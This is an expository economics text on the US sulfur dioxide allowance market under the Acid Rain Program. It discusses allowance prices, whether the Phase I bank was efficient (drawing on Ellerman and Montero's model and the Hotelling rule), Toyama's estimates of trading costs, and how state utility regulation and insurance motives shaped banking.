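In 1993 the Electric Power Research Institute, the power industry's research organization, forecast an allowance price of $250 for Phase I, or $273 in 1995 dollars. The few trades reported by then had been at $250 to $300. But allowances sold for only $131 at EPA's first auction in March 1993. Some economists blamed the auction's design for the low price, but prices in private trading later settled near the same level, averaging $149 in the third quarter of 1994.

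Prices then fell further as companies learned from emissions reports EPA published in 1995 that the plants were emitting much less than expected. The average price fell from $136 in the first quarter of 1995 to $117 in the fourth, and to $82 in the first quarter of 1996. At the March 1996 auction it was $68. The price did not return to $131 until April 1998.

Montero and Ellerman used a model of the allowance market to find out which surprises could explain the gap. They started with the institute's forecast and added one factor at a time:

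| Factor added | 1995 price | Bank at end of Phase I (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | $273 | 8.15 |
| Lower emissions because of western coal | $173 | 9.32 |
| Voluntary units and credits for early cuts | $163 | 11.34 |
| Heavier use of units with scrubbers | $151 | 11.67 |
| Commitments that companies could not reverse | $106 | 14.50 |
| Actual | $105 (1995–96 average) | 11.65 |

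Western coal accounts for 60 percent of the fall in price, though the shares would differ somewhat if the factors were added in another order. The scrubber bonuses also lowered the price, but they are not among the factors because the original forecast already included them.

Irreversible commitments, such as finished scrubbers, account for another 27 percent. Running a scrubber cost only about $65 per ton removed, so companies kept theirs running even after allowance prices collapsed, which steadily supplied the market with spare allowances. The lowest price, $68, was close to the level at which turning scrubbers off would have saved companies money.

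The final step of the model matches the actual price but overstates the bank by almost 3 million allowances. The step before it matches the bank but puts the price about $45 too high. The model may therefore overstate how many commitments companies could not reverse. Ellerman and Montero later concluded that forecasting errors had little effect on the size of the bank.

*Market Efficiency and the U.S. Market for Sulfur Dioxide Allowances*, a 2014 Congressional Budget Office working paper, found that fundamentals such as coal prices had a fairly weak influence on allowance prices for several years after the market began. The finding suggests caution in interpreting individual price movements. It is compatible with Montero and Ellerman's account, which tries to explain the general level of prices in early Phase I rather than their fluctuations.

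### Whether the bank allowed extra pollution

Critics of emissions trading object that companies can use a large bank of allowances to pollute more later. Moore (2004) pointed out in *The 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments* that power plants emitted 10.6 million tons of SO2 in 2001, 1.65 million more than the cap of 8.95 million. Moore, a former Republican counsel to the Senate environment committee, argued that the program had brought little environmental improvement. Fourteen years after the law passed, 41 percent of the lakes in the Adirondack Mountains of New York were still acidic.

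The cap of 8.95 million tons did not apply until 2010, and EPA issued more allowances than that for 2001. Banked allowances covered about 1.06 million tons of that year's emissions. The condition of the lakes is also weak evidence against banking, because soils and water take many years to recover after emissions fall.

The main reply to the critics is that the limit on total tons emitted since 1995 still held. Burtraw and Swift added that delaying emissions is useful in itself because lakes and soils can start to recover sooner, especially if they can neutralize only a certain amount of acid.

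That reply works best for the roughly 5 million allowances in the early-reduction surplus. For each one, a company emitted one ton less in the 1990s and could emit one ton more later. Total emissions stayed the same, but some came later.

The argument that early cuts offset later emissions works less well for allowances that were spare because low-sulfur coal had become cheaper. The total number of allowances did not change, but companies had made no extra cut in the 1990s to offset the later emissions. Banking let companies use this surplus from a loose cap in later years, which they could not have done if unused allowances had expired each year. But a ban on banking would also have removed companies' main reason to cut emissions early.

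The critics' case is strongest for the voluntary units. The 250,000 excess allowances for 1995 raised the total, so it held only because EPA had made it larger. Montero concluded that the provision would increase emissions.

The scrubber bonuses also raised the total number of allowances, but Congress had limited them to 3.5 million in advance. The public got years of lower emissions in return for the extra allowances if a bonus persuaded a company to build a scrubber, but a company that would have built one anyway just gained the right to emit more SO2 later.

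## How large an efficient bank would have been

Wherever their spare allowances came from, companies could have sold them or emitted more SO2 in the 1990s. Instead they kept 11.65 million of them. Forecasters had disagreed widely about how large the bank would be at the end of Phase I:

| Forecaster | Date | Bank (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Electric Power Research Institute | August 1993 | 5 to 10, probably near the top |
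| General Accounting Office | December 1994 | 2 |
| Resources Data International | mid-1995 | 15 |
| Electric Power Research Institute | April 1997 | 10 to 15 |
| Actual | end of 1999 | 11.65 |

Ellerman and Montero collected these forecasts. The General Accounting Office audited government programs for Congress. Resources Data International, a consulting firm for the coal and power industries, caused a small stir with its forecast, which it made when the first emissions reports came out. If companies had repeated their 1995 surplus every year, the bank would have reached about 17 million allowances. In 1997, with a full year of data, the institute still called the size of the bank "surprisingly uncertain".

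In the late 1990s many economists, including Ellerman and Montero, thought that companies were banking too many allowances. Checking whether they were right requires an estimate of the bank that would have minimized the total cost of cutting emissions.

### Why companies save allowances before a limit tightens

Suppose a company can cut one more ton of SO2 today for $100, and expects to pay $200 for its last ton in five years, after the limit tightens. If it makes the extra cut today and saves the allowance, it can skip the $200 cut later. At 4 percent interest, $100 grows to about $122 in five years, so the company gains about $78. Each extra cut makes the next cut today more expensive, and each saved allowance lets the company skip the most expensive cut remaining in the future. The company therefore keeps making extra cuts until today's marginal abatement cost, plus interest, equals the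 marginal cost it expects later.

Companies also compare their costs with the allowance price, so the price has to follow the same pattern:

price in a year's time = price today × (1 + interest rate)

Under the Hotelling rule, the price of allowances should rise at the rate of interest. The economist Harold Hotelling derived the rule in 1931 for exhaustible resources such as minerals. If people expected the price to rise faster than interest, they would buy allowances to hold, which would raise today's price. If they expected it to rise more slowly, they would sell. The rule should fit allowances better than minerals, because allowances cost nothing to extract and the law sets their supply.

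The rule gives the growth rate of the price but not its level. Two closing conditions settle the level:

- By the date the bank runs out, companies have used every allowance issued so far.
- From that date on, emissions equal the cap.

Only one starting price avoids both a sudden jump in costs and unused allowances. If the price starts lower, companies cut too little and run out of allowances early, so their costs jump. If it starts higher, they reach the later years with allowances they have no use for.

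Schennach (1998) worked out these conditions for the Acid Rain Program in *The Economics of Pollution Permit Banking*. She showed that banking must eventually end if, after the single tightening of the cap in 2000, the cost of meeting it rises more slowly than the interest rate, because nobody then gains by holding allowances indefinitely. She also showed that, as long as companies always have enough allowances to cover their emissions, the total number of extra early allowances matters but the year in which EPA issues them does not. An estimate of the efficient bank therefore needs no special treatment of the large allocations in 1995 and 1996.

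The ban on borrowing has little effect while companies want to save allowances, but it starts to matter when the bank is empty. The price can then rise more slowly than the interest rate, because nobody can borrow allowances to profit from the difference. Hasegawa and Salant (2015), in *The Dynamics of Pollution Permits*, point out that the ban is looser than Schennach assumed. Companies settle their accounts only once a year, so they can be short of allowances between settlements.

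Here, "efficient" describes the timing of cuts that minimizes companies' discounted costs for a given total of emissions. Hasegawa and Salant cite work by the economists Catherine Kling and Jonathan Rubin showing that this timing is usually not the best for the public if the harm, such as damage to lakes and lungs, depends on how much companies emit in each year.

### A two-period example

Suppose that without a program, companies would emit 10 units of SO2 in each of two periods. They receive 8 allowances in the first period and 4 in the second. The marginal cost of cutting emissions equals the number of units cut, so the third unit costs 3. The periods are five years apart and the interest rate is 4 percent a year, so 1 in the first period is worth 1.04⁵ = 1.217 in the second.

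Without banking, companies have to cut 2 units and then 6. The marginal cost triples, although interest justifies a rise of only 22 percent. If they bank B allowances, they cut 2 + B units in the first period and 6 − B in the second. The Hotelling rule requires

6 − B = 1.217 × (2 + B)

which gives B = 1.61. Companies cut 3.61 units in the first period and 4.39 in the second, and 4.39 is 1.217 times 3.61. They emit 6.39 units and then 5.61, which adds up to the 12 allowances issued. The bank runs out at the end of the second period. If the cap stayed at 4 after that, emissions would have to equal it.

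The total cost of cutting q units is q²/2. Without banking, the cuts cost 2 in the first period and 18 in the second, for a total of 16.8 after discounting the second. With banking, the total is 14.4, or 14 percent less.

Now suppose companies would have emitted 11 units in each period instead of 10:

| | 10 units, no banking | 10 units, banking | 11 units, banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts in first period | 2 | 3.61 | 4.51 |
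| Cuts in second period | 6 | 4.39 | 5.49 |
| Bank | 0 | 1.61 | 1.51 |

Companies respond to the extra unit almost entirely by cutting more, and the bank barely changes. Without banking, they would now have to cut 3 units in the first period and 7 in the second. The gap is still 4 units, so they have almost as much reason as before to cut early. The bank shrinks a little because the same gap is now smaller relative to the cost of the first-period cuts.

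Extra allowances have a much larger effect. If companies would emit 10 units without any cuts and receive 9 allowances in the first period instead of 8, the efficient bank rises from 1.61 to 2.16. They save a little more than half of the extra allowance and use the rest to cut emissions less. Cheap western coal lowered emissions in both phases, so in theory it should have changed the efficient bank very little. The scrubber bonuses and the excess allowances for voluntary units came almost entirely in Phase I, so they should have enlarged it.

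Companies would bank even if the first cap required no cuts. If they would emit 8 units in each period without a cap and received 8 allowances in the first, they would still cut 1.80 units in that period and bank 1.80 allowances, because the second period requires a cut of 4. Ellerman and Montero draw the same conclusion for carbon dioxide programs, where they expect the first caps to be easy to meet.

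### Ellerman and Montero's model

Ellerman and Montero applied this reasoning to the real program in a 2005 working paper, published in The Energy Journal in 2007. Their model runs in continuous time from 1995 and solves for the date when the bank runs out. It treats the industry as a single market in which marginal cost rises in proportion to the tons cut. The cost curve becomes flatter in 2000, when newly covered units add more ways to cut emissions.

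Together, the Hotelling rule and the two closing conditions determine how much companies cut at every moment:

cuts in Phase I = 0.83 × Q × e^(−r(T − t))

cuts in Phase II = Q × e^(−r(T − t))

Here t is the time since the start of 1995, T is the time when the bank runs out, r is the discount rate, and Q is the cut that the cap requires at T. The exponential factor makes the cuts, and so the marginal cost, grow at the rate r. To solve the model, one looks for the T at which total emissions since 1995 equal total allowances. The main inputs are these (tons and allowances in millions):

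| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Allowances in Phase I | 7.62 a year | Five-year average |
| Allowances in Phase II | 9.39 a year | Expected average for 2000 to 2009 |
| Counterfactual emissions in 1995, Phase I units | 9.07 | 1993 emission rates |
| Counterfactual emissions in 1995, all units | 15.79 | Adds the 1995 emissions of units that joined in 2000 |
| Growth of counterfactual emissions | 0.65% a year | Forecast for EPA in 1995 |
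| Phase I units' share of all cuts | 0.83 | Cuts in 2000 to 2002 |

The growth rate of SO2 emissions is uncertain. Studies from around 1990 put growth in fossil-fuel power at 1.5 to 2.5 percent a year. Their forecasts for SO2 ranged from a decline of 1 percent a year to growth of 1.25 percent, depending on assumptions about coal plant closures, nuclear power and new gas plants. Ellerman and Montero used 0 and 1.25 percent as their low and high cases.

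The discount rate depends on the risk of holding allowances. Investors demand a higher return on a risky asset, but only for the risk they cannot remove by holding many different assets. Economists measure that risk by the asset's beta, which shows how strongly its returns move with the stock market. A beta of 1 means that the asset moves in line with the market on average, and a beta of 0 means that the two are unrelated. Ellerman and Montero compared monthly returns on allowances from August 1994 to December 2003 with two stock indexes. They found a beta of 0.17 against the S&P 500 (standard error 0.14) and 0.09 against the NASDAQ (standard error 0.08), neither significantly different from zero.

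The result surprised them. They explained that allowance prices depend heavily on price differences between fuels and on other environmental rules, and that these hardly affect the profits of most publicly traded companies. They concluded that the right discount rate was close to the return on safe government bonds. Ten-year Treasury notes paid about 3.5 percent a year after inflation between 1993 and 1996, and any risk premium would add at most half a percentage point.

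That rate may be too low because a stock market comparison cannot easily detect the risk of rule changes. Hasegawa and Salant note that governments can change the rules of a permit market at any time, and can make a bank worthless or much more valuable. Suppose holders see a 3 percent chance each year that their allowances will lose all value. Then the price has to rise about 3 percentage points faster than interest in the years without such a loss, or nobody would hold them. Ellerman and Montero's evidence covers nine years in which allowances kept their legal value.

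### The fit with Phase I

With a real discount rate of 4.0 percent and emissions growth of 0.65 percent, the model closely reproduces the bank's growth from 1995 to 1999. Ellerman and Montero plotted the alternatives as curves. Solving their equation for the same cases, and for a discount rate of 9 percent, gives approximately these results:

| Real discount rate | Growth of counterfactual emissions | Bank at end of 1999 (millions) | Bank runs out |
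|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.65% | 11.4 | 2011 |
| 3% | 0.65% | 13.0 | 2015 |
| 5% | 0.65% | 10.2 | 2009 |
| 4% | 0% | 9.5 | 2009 |
| 4% | 1.25% | 13.8 | 2015 |
| 9% | 0.65% | 7.3 | 2005 |

The actual bank of 11.65 million is well inside the range of 9.5 to 13.8 million in the first five rows. Of the early forecasts, the General Accounting Office's 2 million is far too low to be efficient on any of these assumptions, and Resources Data International's 15 million is somewhat too high.

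The agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, because Ellerman and Montero knew the path of the bank when they looked for the discount rate and growth rate that would match it. Other combinations, such as a higher discount rate with faster growth, would give a similar bank. Ellerman and Montero showed that the matching values are reasonable for the early 1990s. They describe the bank as "reasonably efficient" and say that the uncertainties are too great for any exact claim.

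Whether the bank was too large depends heavily on the discount rate. A company that discounted at 9 percent a year would want a bank of only about 7.3 million allowances, which would make the actual one 60 percent too large. *The Temporal Efficiency of SO2 Emissions Trading*, an earlier version of Ellerman and Montero's study, explained that economists had seen too much banking partly because people had used a higher discount rate than the behavior of allowance prices justified.

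Without the 3.3 million bonus allowances for scrubbers, the model's efficient bank at the end of 1999 would have been about 8.8 million allowances instead of 11.4 million, assuming companies had the same options for cutting emissions at the same cost. This supports the earlier estimate that generous allocations explain a large part of the bank. An efficient bank can include many windfall allowances because the model takes the number of allowances as given and calculates only when companies should use them.

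Companies also keep a safety stock, which the main model leaves out. Ellerman and Montero tested a permanent stock of 1.8 million allowances and found that it would enlarge the bank at the end of Phase I by less than 2 percent.

### Mistaken forecasts of emissions

Companies overestimated what their emissions would have been without the program. To see whether this would have distorted the bank, Ellerman and Montero varied the starting level of those emissions by up to 20 percent in either direction and solved the model again. The efficient price for 1995 ranged from $54 to $162 per ton, compared with $107 in the central case, but the bank at the end of 1999 stayed between 11.06 and 12.14 million allowances.

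Over the five years of Phase I, the covered units would have emitted about 18 million tons more in the highest case than in the lowest, but the efficient bank differs by only about 1 million tons. Nearly all of the adjustment is in the cuts that companies need to reach the current cap. The other large effect is on when the bank runs out. Solving the equation for the two extremes gives about 2009 if emissions are 20 percent higher and about 2017 if they are 20 percent lower.

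Higher emissions make the efficient bank slightly larger in the real program, whereas they made it slightly smaller in the two-period example. This is because the program's two phases covered different plants. Phase I units accounted for 57 percent of counterfactual emissions but about 83 percent of the cuts available at any given price, so the units that joined in 2000 added a much larger share of emissions than of available cuts. If emissions are higher everywhere, the cost of meeting the cap therefore rises more in Phase II than in Phase I, which gives companies more reason to save allowances.

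Ellerman and Montero illustrate this with invented numbers. Half of all emissions come under the first cap, and companies must cut 5 units in the first phase and 15 in the second. When emissions rise, the required cuts become 7.5 and 20. If the plants under the first cap also have half of the opportunities for cuts, the marginal cost rises by $2.50 in both phases, so the gap between the two phases stays at $2.50. If those plants have three-quarters of the opportunities, the gap widens from $6.25 to $7.50.

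In the Acid Rain Program, the two effects nearly cancel. An extra million tons of yearly counterfactual emissions at the start would lower actual emissions during Phase I by about 228,000 tons in total, adding that amount to the bank. Ellerman and Montero warn that this balance came from Congress's choice of plants for Phase I. In a program that covered the same plants throughout, an increase in counterfactual emissions would make the efficient bank smaller, as it does in the two-period example.

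### Cuts that companies cannot undo

All of this assumes that companies can change their plans when they discover a mistake. In the two-period example, suppose companies expect to emit 11 units in each period without cuts and plan to cut 4.51 units in the first, but then learn that they would have emitted only 10. If they can cancel some of the cuts, they cut 3.61 units and bank 1.61 allowances. If they have already paid for all of the cuts and cannot undo them, they emit 5.49 units and bank 2.51. The bank is then 56 percent larger than it should be, because each unit cut by mistake leaves a spare allowance. The marginal cost in the second period falls to 3.49, below the 4.51 in the first.

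Ellerman and Montero originally thought that scrubbers and coal contracts had locked companies into cutting emissions too much in Phase I, and that the companies had banked the excess allowances.

They later traced this view to two mistakes. They had assumed that a large error in counterfactual emissions would greatly change the efficient bank, but it mostly changes the cuts needed to meet the current cap. They had also underestimated how much companies could adjust by cancelling or postponing coal switching. In the final version of the study, these two mistakes replaced the discount rate as the main explanation of the earlier verdict.

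Part of the case for reversibility is circular. Ellerman and Montero reason that if the bank was about the right size, companies must have been able to undo enough of their plans. That follows only if their discount rate is right. At a rate of 9 percent, the same bank would be more than 4 million allowances too large, and irreversible emission cuts would be an obvious explanation.

However, in their earlier work on prices, Montero and Ellerman needed irreversible commitments to explain the low price of 1995 and 1996, though these made their simulated bank too large. Their newer model produces a 1995 price of $107 without any irreversible cuts, but they set the height of its cost curve to match 2001 prices, so the price level is not an independent check on the model.

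Even if the bank was an efficient size, companies filled it inefficiently because they had built some scrubbers too early. Ellerman and Montero conclude that suppliers of low-sulfur coal bore part of the cost, because demand for their coal fell more than it would have if companies could also have cancelled scrubbers. This waste shrank as allowance prices rose toward the level companies had originally expected.

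### Tests of the allowance price

The size of the bank is only one way to judge whether companies saved sensibly. The Hotelling rule also makes a claim about prices, and economists have tested it directly. Alberola and Chevallier (2007), in *European Carbon Prices and Banking Restrictions*, set out a regression that they adapted from an earlier study of the SO2 market by the economists Gloria Helfand, Michael Moore and Yimin Liu. In simplified form it is

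price change over the next month = a + b × (safe interest rate × current price) + c × (stock market return above the safe rate × current price) + error

If the Hotelling rule holds, b equals 1. The coefficient c measures the risk premium. The constant a accounts for the convenience of holding allowances, since a company that values a buffer against unexpected emissions will hold them even if their price rises more slowly.

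Helfand, Moore and Liu (2006) tested the Hotelling rule on monthly SO2 prices and rejected it, which is the most direct evidence against efficient banking. EPA's project description, *Testing for Efficiency of the SO2 Allowance Market*, lists four planned versions of the test on prices from 1994 to 2003, including versions that allow for unexpected news and for risk. The rejection is therefore harder to dismiss than one based on a simple comparison of prices with interest rates.

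Still, the rule is hard to test on nine years of prices. At 6 percent annual interest, an allowance worth $150 should gain about 75 cents in a month, but the average price fell by $35 between the last quarter of 1995 and the first quarter of 1996. Unexpected price changes of that size can hide the effect of interest for years.

The result also depends on the starting date. The price was about $150 in late 1994 and averaged $185 in 2001, a rise of roughly 3 percent a year, below even the inflation-adjusted interest rate. Measured from the March 1996 low of $68, the rise was about 20 percent a year. Ellerman and Montero describe the price after early 1996 as rising erratically along a Hotelling path. But 20 percent a year is much too fast for a discount rate of 4 percent, unless holders of allowances kept getting good news or the 1996 price was too low.

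The rule may also fail because power companies are regulated. Hasegawa and Salant summarize a model by Mark Cronshaw and Jamie Kruse in which companies with regulated profits are willing to keep allowances even if the price rises at less than the interest rate. Many power companies in the 1990s were regulated this way, so if they behaved as in the model, they could have held a larger bank than unregulated companies would have wanted.

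Other price studies reached mixed results, partly because they tested different things:

- *Intertemporal pricing of sulfur dioxide allowances*, an MIT working paper, examined the forward market, where people trade allowances for later delivery, and judged that it had become reasonably efficient.
- *Informational efficiency of the US SO2 permit market* (2006) used methods from financial economics to test how well prices reflected available information. The conclusion was that the market was efficient in economic terms, although the statistical evidence left some room for doubt.
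- Boutabba, in *Investigating efficiency in the U.S sulfur dioxide permit market*, tested whether futures prices gave unbiased forecasts of later allowance prices. He found that they did not, which suggests that traders could have made a profit from the errors.

None of these studies tests whether the bank was the right size. A price can reflect all the latest news and still lead companies to save too many allowances, for example because they expect the wrong cap. EPA's evidence on volatility is weaker still, because a stable price, though easier to plan around, can be at the wrong level. The agency's *Allowance Markets Assessment* (2009) divided the standard deviation of the allowance price by its average and got 0.27 for August 1994 to December 2003, compared with 0.32 to 0.75 for energy companies of similar market value.

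In *Market Efficiency and the U.S. Market for Sulfur Dioxide Allowances*, the economists Hitaj and Stocking found that fundamentals had only a weak influence on early allowance prices, so those prices did not yet reflect marginal abatement costs. In the 2016 version, they found later prices "not inconsistent with" an efficient market until a court decision in mid-2008. The weak early influence matters most for Phase I. More than half of the Phase I bank had accumulated by the end of 1996, so companies probably built much of it while the price was a poor guide to costs.

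Companies could have been badly wrong about the price of allowances and still saved roughly the right number. In Ellerman and Montero's simulations, the efficient price for 1995 triples between the lowest and highest cases, while the bank changes by about a tenth. Errors could also have offset each other, because a high discount rate would have made companies save too little and irreversible scrubbers would have made them save too much. The size of the bank alone therefore cannot show whether companies planned well or made offsetting errors.

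Montero (2002), in *Testing the Efficiency of a Tradeable Permits Market*, is more optimistic about using the total bank to judge efficiency. He argues that when a cap tightens and companies can bank allowances, the path of the bank is enough to detect whether some companies are staying out of the market or have enough power to influence the price. This is useful because regulators publish the size of the bank but rarely know each company's costs.

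The industry total can also hide differences between companies. Ellerman and Montero accept that some companies may have hoarded allowances and others sold them too cheaply, but they think such cases were too few to affect the overall bank noticeably. Checking this requires data on individual companies. Toyama (2023) used such data in *Dynamic Incentives and Permit Market Equilibrium in Cap-and-Trade Regulation* to build a model that includes trading costs.

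## How individual firms used banking

Ellerman and Montero judged the bank as a single total. If trading had cost nothing, there would have been nothing else to judge. A company with 5,000 spare allowances in 1997 could have kept them until 2001, or sold them, earned interest on the money and bought back 5,000 in 2001. If the allowance price rose at the interest rate, both choices would have cost the same. Toyama points out that a model without trading costs therefore cannot predict how many allowances any one company will save.

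Real companies did not treat the two choices as equal. Toyama's data cover 138 companies from 1995 to 2003. In 27 percent of cases, a company went a whole year without trading with any other company, and small companies traded least often. A company with a bank does not need to trade every year, so these gaps may mean little. But they raise the question of why companies kept the allowances they did. They had at least four possible reasons:

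- smoothing costs over time, by making cheap cuts before 2000 to avoid expensive ones afterwards
- insurance against a shortage, for example after a surge in electricity demand
- reluctance to trade, because selling was costly, unfamiliar or unrewarding
- mistaken expectations about the price, which could make a company save too many allowances or too few

Ellerman and Montero's main model includes only smoothing. Economists have had to infer companies' reasons for banking allowances from the coal they bought and the trades they made.

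A company could also hoard allowances to push up the price. Toyama cites the economists Matti Liski and Juan-Pablo Montero, who studied the four utilities with the largest allocations and found that their trading did not fit this motive.

### Saving for the tighter limit

The timing of the cuts is the clearest sign of smoothing. In Toyama's data, the coal units covered from 1995 lowered their emission rates again in 1999, a year before the limit tightened. A company considering only its 1999 limit had no reason to make that cut. Coal units that joined in 2000 kept their old rates until 1999. Most of them received no allowances before 2000, so cutting early would have given them few to save.

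Allowance prices are also consistent with smoothing. Toyama puts the average inflation-adjusted price at about $200 in 1999 and between $120 and $200 after that. If companies had not saved allowances, the price should have jumped in 2000, when the emissions limit became much stricter.

Even a company that never traded would bank allowances when the cap was loose and use them when it was tight. This pattern shows that companies looked ahead, but not whether each one saved a sensible amount or whether the companies with the cheapest emissions cuts made them.

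### What it cost to trade

Toyama built a model of the whole market to answer those questions. Each year, a company in the model starts with its saved allowances and a new allocation, then chooses the sulfur content of its coal, how many allowances to buy or sell, and how many to carry forward. At the start of each phase, it also decides how much of its coal capacity to fit with scrubbers. The allowance price settles at the level where purchases equal sales. Toyama fixes each unit's electricity output at its actual level, because the program lowered the use of covered units by only 0.6 to 3.8 percentage points.

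The program had no central exchange, and most companies traded in pairs, often through a broker. Toyama therefore included two trading costs. One is a one-time cost of entering the market, such as setting up a trading desk. The other is a cost per allowance that rises with the size of the trade, since a company that wants many allowances may have to find several partners.

Nobody recorded trading costs, so Toyama inferred them. Data on about 298,000 coal deliveries show how much more plants paid for lower-sulfur coal, which gives each company's cost of cutting one more ton of emissions. Without trading costs, every company would keep cutting until that cost equaled the allowance price. Toyama treats the difference between that cost and the allowance price as the cost of trading.

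The median trading cost was $32.10 per allowance and the mean was $46.10, at a time when allowances sold for $100 to $200. Large companies paid only slightly less than small ones. Entering the market cost an average of about $640,000, but that estimate is imprecise because 91 percent of the companies traded at least once.

Suppose an allowance sells for $150, and the buyer and seller each pay $32 in trading costs. The buyer pays $182 in total, so it cuts its own emissions until the next ton would cost $182. The seller keeps $118, so it stops cutting when the next ton would cost $118. If the seller cut one more ton and the buyer one fewer, total emissions would stay the same and the two companies together would save $64.

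The same costs discourage a company from selling allowances that it will need again. If the company with 5,000 spare allowances sells one for $150, it keeps $118, which grows to about $138 in four years at 4 percent interest. By then the price has risen at the same rate to about $175, and buying an allowance back costs $207. The company loses about $69 per allowance, or roughly $350,000 on all 5,000, compared with keeping them.

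These estimates are probably too high because, as Toyama acknowledges, any difference in fuel costs that the coal data miss will show up as a trading cost. The $32 represents everything that kept companies from trading freely, rather than a fee anyone charged. It includes brokers' commissions, the effort of finding a trading partner, and inexperience.

### What banking was worth

Toyama then changed the rules in the model and compared the results with a simulation of the actual program. The figures are totals for 1995 to 2003:

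| Change to the program | Companies' costs | Harm to health and the environment |
|---|---|---|
| No banking between 1999 and 2000 | +$325 million | +$923 million |
| No trading costs | −$814 million | −$2,437 million |
| A constant tax per ton instead of allowances | −$773 million | −$3,105 million |

In the first simulation, companies could save allowances within each phase, but those left over at the end of 1999 expired. Their costs rose by $325 million, about a third of one percent of the $93.9 billion they spent, mostly on fuel. Some allowances expired unused because their owners had never entered the market or because selling them would have cost more than they were worth.

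The harm rose by a net $923 million. Emitting more in Phase I added $1,247 million, and a shift of emissions toward places where they did less harm subtracted $325 million. Costs also rose by $325 million. Toyama assumes that each ton does the same harm whenever a plant emits it, and then discounts harm in later years, so early cuts count as a benefit only because of discounting. If a ton does more harm when total emissions are high, banking was worth more than Toyama estimates.

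Removing trading costs had a larger effect than removing banking. Companies that could cut emissions cheaply cut more and sold the allowances they no longer needed. Harm also fell, mainly because emissions moved away from the places where they did the most damage.

Toyama concludes that banking is valuable mostly because trading is costly. If trading had no transaction costs, it would cost companies only $41 million less than a constant tax, which involves no allowances to save, so banking seems to add little in that case.

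That comparison probably understates the value of banking. A constant tax already spreads cuts fairly evenly over time, because emitting a ton costs the same in 1997 as in 2001. In a market without banking, the price would be low in Phase I and jump in 2000, even if trading cost nothing. Toyama did not simulate such a market. The first row of the table is better evidence of banking's value, though only for companies that also faced trading costs.

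### Whether trading costs made the bank too large

Trading costs make the bank larger when a company that would like to sell keeps its allowances, and smaller when a company that would like to buy cheap allowances in Phase I and save them for Phase II buys fewer. Of the 138 companies, 88 owned only units that joined the program in 2000, so buying was the main way for them to build up a stock early.

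In the version published in 2024, the effect on buyers is stronger. Without trading costs, companies would have saved more allowances in Phase I than they do in the simulation of the actual program. Toyama's April 2019 draft concluded the opposite, that trading costs had made the bank too large. The estimated trading costs hardly changed between the two versions, and their median in the draft was $36.

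Toyama does not explain the reversal in the main text of the published article. Unlike the published version, the draft covered 114 companies and let them change how much electricity they generated. It also let total emissions change, and they rose from 53.2 to 57.7 million tons when trading costs disappeared.

The sampled companies supplied only about 0.5 million of the allowances needed for those extra 4.5 million tons, by ending 2003 with a smaller bank. The other 4 million or so must have come from sellers outside the sample, such as brokers and utilities that Toyama had dropped from the data. Companies that can buy so many more allowances from outsiders have less need to save their own.

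In the published version, Toyama fixed the outsiders' supply and the 2003 bank at their levels in the simulation of the actual program. When Toyama let the 2003 bank vary as well, total costs changed by only $43 million, so fixing the bank is unlikely to explain the reversal. The outsiders' supply is a more plausible reason, although none of the published simulations tests it separately.

The effect of trading costs on the size of the bank therefore depends on details of the model, and neither answer deserves much confidence. The revision did not change the findings that trading costs kept companies from making some cheap emission cuts and that banking lowered companies' total costs anyway.

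### State regulators

Part of the reluctance to trade came from how states regulated electricity prices. In the 1990s, most private utilities had a local monopoly, and a state public utility commission set their rates to cover reasonable operating costs plus a fair return on capital.

According to *Slow Focus* (Chen 2018), if a utility built a scrubber with the commission's approval, the scrubber counted as capital and earned a return for shareholders. Customers paid for any sulfur dioxide allowances the utility bought and received the revenue from any it sold.

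Suppose a utility sells its 5,000 spare allowances for $150 each. The $750,000 goes to its customers through lower rates. If the utility runs short a few years later, it has to buy allowances and persuade its regulator that the purchase was reasonable. Its managers gain little from selling and take on a risk, so it is easiest for them to keep the allowances.

Many commissions also took years to explain how they would treat allowance trades. Toyama cites Toshi Arimura's *An Empirical Study of the SO2 Allowance Market* (2002), which examined how state regulation affected decisions about individual generating units, and an earlier article by Montero. According to Toyama, the unclear rules discouraged utilities from relying on trading to comply.

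Regulation could also encourage trading. Toyama adds that a commission could let a utility count purchased allowances as capital. If the allowed return exceeded the utility's cost of borrowing, the utility had a reason to buy more allowances than it needed. The general preference for capital spending, which economists call the Averch-Johnson effect, instead favored scrubbers.

Chen's draft estimates how much regulation distorted these choices at 42 private utilities that burned high-sulfur coal in units without scrubbers. These utilities accounted for a little over half of all trading. They behaved as if a dollar spent on allowances mattered only 64 percent as much as a dollar spent on coal. With allowances at $150, such a utility would spend at most about $95 on cleaner coal to free one allowance.

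Toyama and Chen both find a gap between the cost of cleaner coal and the allowance price. Toyama, whose model leaves out utility regulation, attributes the gap to trading costs, while Chen attributes most of it to regulation. Some of Toyama's $32 trading cost may therefore reflect the rules of state commissions, which a better marketplace would not have changed.

### Saving as insurance

A utility with a reserve of allowances can cover unexpected emissions from a hot summer or a broken scrubber. Toyama's model leaves this motive out, because companies in the model know all future prices in advance. Toyama expects that uncertainty made real companies bank more allowances, and that banking therefore lowered their costs by more than the estimated $325 million.

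Rousse and Sévi (2005), in *Behavioral Heterogeneity in the US Sulfur Dioxide Emissions Allowance Trading Program*, looked for this motive in the accounts of 137 utilities. For each utility, they added its yearly allocation to the allowances it carried from 2001 into 2002 and compared the sum with its emissions, allowing for expected growth in electricity sales. They then tested whether utilities facing more risk held larger reserves.

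The main measure of risk was the share of a utility's electricity that came from coal, since a utility that burns only coal cannot switch to another fuel when allowances become expensive. Coal-heavy utilities held larger reserves, and the relationship was statistically significant. Large utilities behaved much like small ones. All the factors together explained only about a fifth of the differences between utilities.

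Rousse and Sévi describe this result as evidence of "imprudence", in a technical sense from the economics of saving. In their model, demand for electricity and the price of allowances rise and fall together. When demand falls, a utility with spare allowances sells less power just as its allowances lose value, and the reverse happens when demand rises. Spare allowances therefore make its profits less steady, so a prudent utility, one that wants steady profits, would hold fewer allowances than it expects to need. Utilities that held more were accepting extra risk for the chance of higher profits.

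That conclusion depends heavily on the model, in which a utility cannot cut emissions and can trade only once, before it knows demand or prices. A manager who keeps a reserve because a shortage would be embarrassing and hard to explain to regulators is careful in the ordinary sense, but would count as imprudent in the model.

Rousse and Sévi's measure of risk also has a problem. It divides each utility's coal share by a measure of its emission rate, so a utility that burns coal but emits little, for example because it has scrubbers, scores high. Such a utility would have many spare allowances for each ton it emits, as TVA's Cumberland plant did, even if its managers had never thought about risk.

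Rousse and Sévi also disregard the allowances each utility held at the start of 2001, reasoning that a utility could reach whatever reserve it wanted by trading. But if trading was as costly as Toyama estimates, many utilities would have kept what they had saved in Phase I.

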